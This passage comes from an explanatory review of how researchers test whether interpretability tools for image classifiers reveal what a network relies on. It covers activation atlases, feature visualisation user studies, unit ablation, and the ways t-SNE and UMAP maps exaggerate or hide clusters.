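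This is much better evidence of reliance than the atlas alone, because the researchers changed the input and measured the output. It shows that something about a baseball can raise the score for sharks enough to change the label. It doesn't show that the network needs teeth or a pink mouth to recognise a real shark. Testing that would require removing them from photographs of sharks. It also doesn't show that the patch works through the pattern Carter and colleagues noticed, just as the dollar signs may not have worked through CLIP's piggy-bank unit.

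The figure of 2 in 5 also doesn't estimate how often an atlas is right, because Carter and colleagues chose the patches by hand and tested them on only one network. They say that some comparisons suggest no patch, and that some images in an atlas make poor patches or have no effect. Patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably. The experiment does support using atlases to form hypotheses, because people found these weaknesses by looking at the atlas and had not known to search for them.

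### What sampling and averaging hide

An atlas includes only one patch from each photograph, so it can easily miss small objects. A middle layer of InceptionV1 divides a photograph into 14 by 14 patches. An object that fills four of these has only a 2 or 3% chance of entering the sample, even when the object matters a great deal for the label.

Averaging loses further information. Suppose half the vectors in a cell are (8, 0) and the other half are (0, 8). Their average is (4, 4), and the synthesised image will probably show a mixture of two patterns that never occurred together. Averaging can also hide an unusual vector, since each vector in a cell of 500 contributes 0.2% of the average.

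How much averaging hides depends on the size of the cells. Carter and colleagues compare cell size to the width of the bars in a histogram, and warn that the wrong size can hide important features. In some of their atlases, the cells become smaller as the viewer zooms in. The settings of UMAP or t-SNE can also change the result considerably. The researchers tried grouping the vectors with k-means and other clustering algorithms instead of a grid, but found the resulting images harder to interpret, a judgement they acknowledge is subjective.

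Some patterns may exist only on the flat map. Carter and colleagues traced a path through the fruit region along which the number of fruits seems to increase, and another that runs from open water across beaches to rocky cliffs. They drew these paths after making the map, and do not know whether similarly smooth paths exist in activation space.

Atlases are also difficult to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, and even two slightly different networks can have atlases that are hard to compare. If a developer retrained a network to stop it from using water as evidence for sea animals, a new atlas would not readily show whether this had worked.

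### Grouping vectors, units or classes

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object in *TopoAct* that an atlas averages vectors that may be neighbours only on the flat map, so they group vectors in activation space instead. They sorted 300,000 vectors from InceptionV1 by length into 70 overlapping ranges, used DBSCAN to find groups within each range, and linked groups that shared vectors. They then synthesised an image from the average of each group. In one middle layer, a chain of groups splits into two branches. The images in one branch resemble animals' legs, and those in the other resemble distorted human faces. The group at the fork includes vectors from photographs of rugby players and elephants, which show both legs and faces. The same vectors were scattered on t-SNE and UMAP maps, with no visible fork. But the branches stood out when Rathore and colleagues applied PCA to these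 vectors and about 86,000 of their neighbours, so the fork is probably not an artefact of their method. Their images still show averages, however, and can blend different patterns, as the cells of an atlas can.

NeuroCartography, a system from 2021, groups units that detect similar concepts, instead of grouping vectors. It also places units close together on a map if their concepts often occur together. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) groups whole classes. It counts how often each channel is among the most active for each class, and uses UMAP to place classes with similar counts near each other. When a user selects a class, the program shows feature visualisations of its most important channels in every layer, with lines between channels that strongly influence one another. For "tench", a fish, one of these channels responds to hands holding fish. Hohman and colleagues write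 that the network's prediction depends on this channel, but the lines measure how much one channel contributes to another in the next layer, not how much the score for "tench" would fall if the hands were missing.

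## Does a unit's preferred input show what the network relies on?

A picture of hands holding fish shows that a classifier relies on hands to recognise tench only if two conditions hold. The channel it visualises must respond to hands in ordinary photographs, and the score for "tench" must depend on that channel. Researchers have tested these conditions separately, and a unit can meet the first without meeting the second. For example, the grass unit in the muzzle-only cow classifier responds to grass in photographs, but the score for "cow" doesn't depend on it.

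### Comparing synthetic images with photographs

If a synthesised image for the label "cat" shows how a classifier recognises photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units as those photographs do in the layers before the output. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this in InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They visualised the output units because researchers know in advance which photographs should activate each one.

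For every layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly two images activate the units. The correlation is high if both images put the units in nearly the same order from most to least active. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs and 0.3 between a cat and an aeroplane. If the synthesised cat has a correlation of 0.32 with the cat photographs, it scores (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

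The synthesised images had similarity scores close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers. In these layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat differed from those for the synthesised cat about as much as from those for a pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The result also fits the map of dog breeds in the VITAL study, where the Fourier-basis images landed far from every photograph.

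Feature visualisation is meant to leave things out, so some mismatch is expected. A synthesised aeroplane without a sky will not activate the sky units that most photographs of aeroplanes activate. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the two kinds of image may differ in simple features such as colours and edges. But the mismatch continued into layers that other researchers have described as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects, and a missing sky seems unlikely to explain all of it. The check covered only output units, so it does not show how well a hidden unit's visualisation would match the photographs that excite it.

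Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They recommend using them to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Nguyen and colleagues used them this way. Their synthesised images showed branches without birds, which prompted them to test a captioning network on an edited photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its responses to natural images. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations.

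### What a maximum leaves open

A better optimiser might produce images that pass this check. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about a limitation that would remain even with a perfect optimiser.

Suppose a unit's response f(x) lies between 0 and 1 for every image x, and every pixel value also lies between 0 and 1. A researcher knows which images give the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, and wants to predict the response to other images. Always guessing the value halfway between the two known responses can never be wrong by more than half the range between them. The theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same most and least preferred images and the same two responses, for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range.

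This remains true if the researcher knows that f is a neural network, or that it never decreases as a pixel gets brighter. Geirhos and colleagues prove a similar result for convex functions, whose graphs curve only upwards. Take two units that each see a single pixel of brightness x:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰

Both functions are convex and give 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so white is the preferred input of both units. For a light grey pixel with x = 0.8, the first unit responds with 0.8 and the second with about 0.11. Someone who knew only the responses to black and white could not tell whether light grey produces a strong or weak response.

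With more than one pixel, even units that compute weighted sums can have the same preferred input while relying on the pixels to different degrees. The units 0.9 × pixel 1 + 0.1 × pixel 2 and 0.1 × pixel 1 + 0.9 × pixel 2 both respond most to two white pixels and least to two black ones. When only the first pixel is white, the first unit responds with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. Erhan and colleagues' limit on the length of the image would give these two units different preferred inputs, but it would not help with deeper units, whose responses are not weighted sums of pixels.

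The theorem rules out a guarantee for all possible units, but units in trained networks may behave more regularly than its counterexamples. Researchers have tested whether preferred inputs are informative in practice by asking people to make predictions from them.

### Predicting responses to photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs excited the channel strongly. The other photograph excited it weakly. The reference images were either synthesised with the method of Olah and colleagues or real photographs from ImageNet. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that excited the channel most and nine that excited it least. Guessing would be correct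 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with real images |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least exciting, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Most and least exciting, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One most exciting image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, performance was close to chance, so the synthetic images helped. But real images helped more, although the researchers had intended them as a simple baseline, and participants gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with them. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not. Choosing channels with especially readable visualisations made no significant difference.

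Real reference images may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also real. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on natural images because people want to explain how units respond to natural inputs. This seems right for studying what a network relies on in ordinary use. It is less clearly right for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar images, where a synthetic image might reveal something that no photograph does.

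A fairer test of feature visualisation uses a task where real photographs should mislead people. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them. If so, people who see synthetic images should be better at predicting how hiding part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowd workers, again on InceptionV1. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel. In one copy, a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covered the spot where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the spot where it reduced it least. Participants guessed which copy still excited the channel more.

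Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 60% when they had no reference images. Accuracy was also 66 or 67% with real top examples, with a mixture of real and synthetic images, and with real images blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy whose main object is still visible, regardless of the channel, gives about 63%.

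So synthetic images showed no advantage on the task where their advocates would expect one. The test is somewhat coarse, though, because a single large square can hide both a dog's eyes and much of its face. Knowing which of the two excites the channel would then not help a participant choose. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that other shapes and kinds of intervention could give a different result.

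These studies used photographs near the top of the channel's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine image models. For every model, real top examples helped participants more than synthetic images. When the test used the most and least exciting photographs, participants with real examples scored about 80%. The researchers then made the test harder for two of the models by taking the strongly exciting photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply with real examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images.

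A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so this is not a demanding test. The researchers also checked whether such photographs belonged to a separate peak in the unit's activations, which would suggest a different kind of behaviour and make the task unfair. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly.

Both models in the harder test were versions of ResNet-50, but researchers had developed the visualisation method mostly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's main settings for each model, but a method designed for ResNet-50 might still do better. None of the three studies tested newer methods such as VITAL.

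### Corrections to the human studies

The scores in these tests are too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that a participant can choose correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to. If one of the two photographs resembles the least exciting reference images, the other must be the answer. To measure this, they reran trials from the 2023 study but replaced the most exciting images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should carry almost no information about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a model built from attention layers instead of convolutions.

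This correction reverses the order of the two models. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own. The correction probably also affects the 82% and 92% in the first study, because participants there saw the least exciting images too. Real photographs still have an advantage after the correction, and Borowski and colleagues also found this advantage when they showed only the most exciting images.

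Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph that should excite a given feature, and in the other, they describe the feature in words. The study tested directions found by sparse autoencoders, rather than single units, in six vision models, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each direction, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine real photographs that excited it strongly, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs mattered.

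Median scores ranged from 71 for a model called DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained in the ordinary way to label photographs, where clicking at random would score 50. People who saw several kinds of evidence together could therefore often tell where a feature was present in a new photograph. The experiment does not show how much the synthetic image contributed, because nobody did the task without it. Researchers also have reason not to trust their own feeling of having understood a picture, since participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest score.

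Researchers usually respond to the poor results of synthetic images by viewing them alongside top examples, as Geirhos and colleagues also recommend. The evidence supports adding these real photographs, but it does not show that synthetic images add much to them, since the mixture did no better than photographs alone in the occlusion test. Synthetic images may still suggest hypotheses that nobody would have formed from photographs, but none of these experiments measured that.

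People cannot do such tests for every unit of a large network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic measure that correlates well with the human scores. It could help a researcher decide which units' top examples are worth interpreting. But how easy a unit is to interpret does not show whether the network uses it.

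### Selective units and important units

To find out whether easily described units matter more to a network, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The result is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. The invented cow classifier that uses grass shows why selectivity might be a poor guide to importance. Its five photographs form two classes, cows and no cows:

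| Unit | Average with cows | Average without cows | Selectivity | Weight in the cow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Muzzle | 5.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sand | 2.3 | 4 | 0.26 | 0 |

The grass unit is the least selective of the three but has as much weight as the muzzle unit. The sand unit is more selective than the grass unit but has no weight.

Morcos and colleagues found something similar in three real networks. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and ablating many highly selective units did little harm. In a network for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of the correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network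 for ImageNet, ablating selective channels did no more damage than ablating others.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which generalise well depend less on single units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and ablated more and more channels in each. The five networks that did best on new images kept their accuracy for longer than the five that did worst. Networks trained to memorise random labels lost accuracy even sooner. If networks that generalise well spread their computation over many units, a single unit's preferred input is less likely to show something the network needs. Morcos and colleagues warn that looking for the inputs that most excite single units "may be misleading".

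They measured importance by the effect on all classes together, which can hide a unit's importance for a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* made this objection in the same year and reported that class selectivity predicts reasonably well how much a unit matters for specific classes.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tests how much a scene classifier relies on particular units by removing them. Removing the four main "ski resort" units, which detect things such as snow and trees, cut its accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes to 64.0%, from 81.4%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

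This is good evidence that the units matter for recognising ski resorts, and they detect things a person would expect to matter. But the researchers chose these units because removing them did the most harm, and only then considered what they detect. Other units might respond to snow just as clearly and make no difference when removed. To test whether preferred inputs show what the network relies on, someone would have to predict from the visualisations alone which units matter for ski resorts, and then remove them.

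Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. An edge detector can be very selective for one angle while responding to images of every class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Ukita found in 2018 that ablating units with a strong preference for one orientation reduced accuracy more than ablating units with a weak one. A clear preferred input may therefore be some evidence of a unit's importance even when its class selectivity is not.

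### Units that can replace one another

Ablating one unit at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose a cow classifier has two identical grass units and computes its score from whichever is more active. A researcher who removes only one will see no change and might conclude that the classifier does not rely on grass, although removing both would show that it does.

*Selectivity considered harmful* cites this kind of redundancy as one reason why ablation studies disagree. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports a small experiment that illustrates it in LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images. The experiment tested five neurons whose activity was associated with reliable answers. Ablating them one at a time changed nothing, and neither did forcing each to an extreme value. Ablating all five lowered overall accuracy by 2 percentage points and accuracy on identifying objects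 by 8.3 points, while ablating five random neurons had no effect. The experiment used only 200 questions, so the overall drop amounts to four answers, and it needs repeating on a larger set.

Another criticism of ablation is less relevant here, because finding out what a particular finished network relies on requires intervening on that network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* notes that ablating a unit shows only what happens to a network that learned to work with that unit, not whether a network needs to learn such a unit at all. To study that, researchers have to discourage selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), for instance, found that class selectivity is important for learning in the early stages. A unit might therefore have a clear preferred input because it was useful at the start of training, even if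 the finished network has little use for it.

### Responses below the maximum

A network may depend on a unit mainly through responses that its preferred input does not show. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from the inputs that excite it most. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and ran the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they recorded the change in accuracy and the change in the loss, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answer, and averaged the two after expressing each as a share of the network's total. They then ranked the images by how strongly they excited the channel and added up the sizes of the effects from the top:

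| Images included, starting with the most exciting | Share of the effect, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 77% | 55% | 85% |

Each of the top 15 images accounts for nearly nine times as much of the effect as an average image, but together they account for less than 1% of it. To account for even a third of a typical channel's effect, someone would need to study more than 5,000 images.

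An effect on this measure can come from many tiny changes in the loss that never change the predicted label. Oikarinen and Weng do not report the shares for only those images whose label changed. They also removed one channel at a time, which could miss redundancy between channels. Still, the distribution would have to be very different for 15 images to represent what a channel does.

The inputs that moderately activate a unit can also differ in subject from those that activate it most. Unit 136 in a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. Descriptions based only on the top examples miss the dogs. The CLIP unit for parts of Africa showed a similar difference. If a researcher saw only unit 136's preferred input and tested it by painting snow out of photographs, the test could succeed and still leave most of the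 unit's role unexplained. A better test would be to ablate the unit and measure the effect separately for photographs of snow and of dogs.

The remedy is to sample images from the whole range of a unit's activation. Cammarata and colleagues did this by hand for their curve detector. Oikarinen and Weng automated it by describing each unit as a weighted sum of concepts. One description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that object. They found the weights by fitting the formula to the unit's responses over the full range. To predict the unit's response to new images, they used a separate model to estimate which concepts were present and put those estimates into the formula.

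For ResNet-50, the predicted and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A description scores 1 if this doesn't change the loss, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as replacing every activation with the unit's average. Their descriptions scored 0.07, and the earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less. Sampling the full range gives a better account of a unit, but a short list of concepts still doesn't capture most of the behaviour that affects the network's output.

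Researchers have had similar difficulty with language models, where the top examples are passages of text. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 read the passages that most activated a neuron and describe what they had in common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether these descriptions identify neurons that affect a model's behaviour. On most tasks, the neurons selected by the descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though neurons for numerical expressions did better. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant pattern worked much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed it most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the study found no task where changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour.

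## Do the groups in an embedding show what the network relies on?

On Rauber and colleagues' map of house numbers, each digit formed two groups, one of light digits and one of dark digits. To conclude from the map that the network relied on this difference, a researcher would have to show that the groups exist in activation space, not only on the flat map, and that the network's output depends on whatever separates them. In the invented cow classifier, beaches and meadows are far apart in activation space, but the output of the muzzle-only version does not depend on that difference.

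### How t-SNE exaggerates groups

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE will show the groups in the data if they are round and well separated in the original space, which is the most favourable case. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that separate groups on the map do not imply separate groups in the data.

Their proof uses a simple property of the neighbour probabilities. Suppose we add the same number C to every squared distance. Because

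exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

the addition multiplies every term in the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the sum. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the map.

This can happen if a layer has units that respond to nothing the inputs share. Imagine that the cow classifier has five extra units, each of which responds to just one of the five photographs, with an activation of 22.4. Any two photographs now differ on two of these units, which adds about 1,000 to their squared distance:

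| Photograph | Distance from the brown cow, before | Distance, after | Neighbour probability at σ = 4, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cow in a pasture | 1.4 | 31.7 | 0.729 |
| Empty meadow | 6.1 | 32.2 | 0.244 |
| Cow on a beach | 10.6 | 33.4 | 0.023 |
| Empty beach | 12.8 | 34.1 | 0.005 |

The five photographs are now almost equally far apart, yet t-SNE would draw the same map.

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is an input's average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart for their size, and a score near 0 means they are hardly separated. If the three meadow photographs form one group and the two beach photographs another, the extra units lower the brown cow's score from 0.68 to 0.05. The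 theorem generalises this result. For any dataset with groups, there is another that has exactly the same possible maps but an average score as close to zero as one likes. They built such a dataset for a real one of 2,638 cells, and its map was hard to tell from the original's.

The impostor keeps the order of every input's neighbours, so t-SNE exaggerates a slight grouping here but does not create one. The exaggeration can be useful if the five extra units are noise, as Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant in the squared distances may help to filter noise out. But a viewer cannot tell from a wide gap whether the network separates two groups strongly or only slightly.

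When the distances between points are all nearly equal, as they often are in data with many dimensions, t-SNE can produce almost any grouping. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1%. Different changes led to very different maps, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same points.

The size of a group on a t-SNE map is also a poor guide to how spread out its members are, because the algorithm chooses a separate curve width σᵢ for each input. If the members of one group are ten times as far apart as those of another, the algorithm makes their curves ten times as wide. The neighbour probabilities then come out the same, and the two groups look about equally large.

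### Hidden groups and misplaced outliers

A map can also fail to show groups that exist. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) present several real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE does not show. Changing the settings or using a better optimiser did not solve the problem, because a map with a lower loss C can show the groups less clearly.

Even one added input can hide the groups in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the groups disappeared from the map. With so many dimensions, points in a cloud are further from one another than from its centre. If the standard deviation along each axis is 1, two points in the same cloud are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about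 45 from the centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received much of their neighbour probability. A PCA map hardly changed. UMAP was less affected by one such point, though several could still change the shape of its groups considerably. Bergam and colleagues placed these points deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident.

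Outliers cause the opposite problem. t-SNE requires every input to have neighbours, so it pulls even a very unusual input towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove that when there are many inputs, the gap between one point and all the others on the map can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. When they mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. A t-SNE map could therefore hide photographs that a network represents unlike any others.

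People do draw unsupported conclusions from such maps. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project's researchers published a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race, and critics objected because the seemingly well-defined groups were an artefact of UMAP. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use flat maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. But they use PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP.

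### Checking a map against the activation vectors

Researchers can test a group on the map by checking the full activation vectors. Karpathy did this informally when he marked in red the photographs that were neighbours on the map but had vectors that were far apart.

A more systematic check of how well the map preserves neighbours counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours in activation space are also among its ten nearest on the map. If the two lists differ in length, the check gives two figures. Precision is the share of neighbours on the map that are also neighbours in activation space, and recall is the share of neighbours in activation space that remain neighbours on the map. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) validates maps this way. No map can be expected to score perfectly. Bergam and colleagues cite their separately published proof that any method with a fixed small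 number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbours for almost all datasets.

To check whether a map exaggerates gaps, a researcher can calculate the silhouette score from the activation vectors and compare it with the score on the map. A high score for neighbours would not show whether the gaps are exaggerated, because the impostor datasets have the same neighbours in the same order.

Repeating the algorithm with different random seeds shows which groups depend on the starting positions. But stable groups are not necessarily real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* warns that maps of some datasets are extremely stable even though they fit noise. Mapping a fresh sample of inputs is a stricter test, because patterns that came from noise in the first sample should not reappear in the second.

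The researcher can also train a simple classifier to distinguish two groups by their full activation vectors, then test it on inputs held out from training. But this test is too easy if the groups come from the map itself, because a classifier will learn to separate two halves of an even cloud of points even though there is no gap between them. It is better to label the groups independently of the map, for example by sorting house numbers into light and dark by hand. Even then, success shows only that the layer contains the information, not that the network relies on it.

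### An easy feature and a hard one

Groups that pass all these checks show which differences between inputs change the activation vectors most. But the output may depend just as much on differences that change the vectors very little. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this by training networks on tasks where they knew exactly what the output should depend on.

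One small network received a row of zeros and ones and had two outputs. The first had to match a single input, which is easy. The second had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of them changes the answer. The remaining inputs were irrelevant. After training, both outputs were correct for every new row in the test.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They predicted each activation vector a from the value of the feature, using the linear formula that fitted best, and calculated

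R² = 1 − (average of ‖a − prediction‖²) / (average of ‖a‖²)

after subtracting the average vector from each a. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a later article about what such results mean for neuroscience, give the figures: the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

If each feature is present in half the inputs, a tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature moves the activation vector about √10, or 3.2, times as far as the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components, the inputs formed two groups that differed only in the easy feature. The hard feature appeared in the third component. It appeared one component later for each additional easy feature in the task, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth.

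t-SNE did better than PCA, since it concentrates on near neighbours. With one easy feature, its map showed groups for both features. With four, a viewer who did not already know about the hard feature would have struggled to notice it. A classifier for photographs probably uses many more than five features.

The network nevertheless relied on the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activation vector with and without this feature, then shifted the network's activations by positive or negative multiples of the difference. This could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature for every input without changing its answer about the easy one. The same method worked for the easy feature, but reversing answers about the hard feature took smaller changes.

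A small movement can matter as much as a large one because the next layer can give it a larger weight. Suppose the easy feature moves the vector by 6 in one direction, and the hard feature moves it by 2 in another. If the output weights are 1 for the easy feature and 3 for the hard one, each feature changes its own score by 6. A map of the embedding shows the sizes of the movements but not the weights.

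### Why the easy feature dominates

Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes. A network usually learns easy features first, and the features it learns first tend to take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close.

The other cause is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways. For example, to detect whether exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on, a network could have one unit for "X without Y" and another for "Y without X", or one for "at least one" and another for "both". The units in these two solutions respond quite differently, so a network that mixes the solutions spreads the hard feature's variance over several patterns. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all combinations of the relevant inputs explained together.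 This made little difference to the gap when the network learned both features at once. But when it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight advantage.

Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. This is partly because variance depends on how often a feature occurs. If both features move the vector equally far, the variance is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the rare one and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the common one. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the model had to report earlier in its output also tended to explain more variance.

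The preference for easy features sometimes reverses, so a researcher cannot correct for it as if it were fixed. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Both learned colour most easily, and it dominated in ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, shape dominated. When the pictures also contained two irrelevant objects, ResNets favoured colour and texture.

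These networks had to output every feature separately. An ordinary classifier can rely on only some of the cues that predict a label, and its prominent features may well be the important ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their network's activations, using labels that an easy feature and a hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one. They also cite a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, which found that simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones still contributed. Large groups on a map are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for what a classifier relies on, but a missing group is much weaker evidence that the classifier does not use a feature.

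### The same bias in single units

Studying units separately does not avoid the problem. In the network with two outputs, most of the 64 units in the last hidden layer responded to the easy feature. Even in the units that carried information about the hard feature, the easy feature usually explained more of the variance.

Suppose a unit computes 6 × easy + 2 × hard, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Feature visualisation would in principle find an input with both features, since that gives the highest response, 8. But the hard feature is present whenever four relevant inputs have an odd sum, which is true of eight of their sixteen possible combinations. The search would produce only one of these, and someone who saw it would have little reason to guess the rule. Lampinen and colleagues did not synthesise preferred inputs, so this is an inference from their results, but it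 suggests that feature visualisation and a dataset embedding could both miss the hard feature. If the two methods agree on the easy feature, that supports the claim that the network represents it, but not that the network relies on nothing else.

Lampinen and colleagues say sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because they are trained to reconstruct activation vectors, and omitting a high-variance feature increases the reconstruction error more than omitting a low-variance one.

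In their 2025 article, Lampinen and colleagues argue that interventions are only a partial remedy. Researchers usually use the same tools, such as PCA or clustering, to choose what to intervene on, so they can confirm that the easy feature affects the output without learning that there is a hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm another's contribution, making the first look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features leave unexplained. This would work at once in the small network, because the easy feature explains only one of the two outputs. It would be much harder for a network with a thousand labels and millions of possible photographs.

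### Grouping inputs by attribution

Since a map of activations leaves out the weights, one reply is to map each unit's contribution to the output instead. For the invented cow classifiers, the contributions are the activations multiplied by the weights in the cow score:

| Photograph | Grass and muzzle contributions, classifier that uses grass | Grass and muzzle contributions, muzzle-only classifier |
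|---|---|---|
| Brown cow in a pasture | (4, 3) | (0, 7.2) |
| White cow in a pasture | (4.5, 2.5) | (0, 6) |
| Empty meadow | (4.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cow on a beach | (0, 3) | (0, 7.2) |
| Empty beach | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The sand unit contributes nothing in either classifier, so it no longer affects the distances. An ordinary map would be the same for both classifiers, but their contributions differ. The brown cow is 4 away from the cow on the beach in the first classifier, while the two cows are at the same point in the second.

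Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this idea to image regions and called it spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. "Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching people's reactions. The method has four steps:

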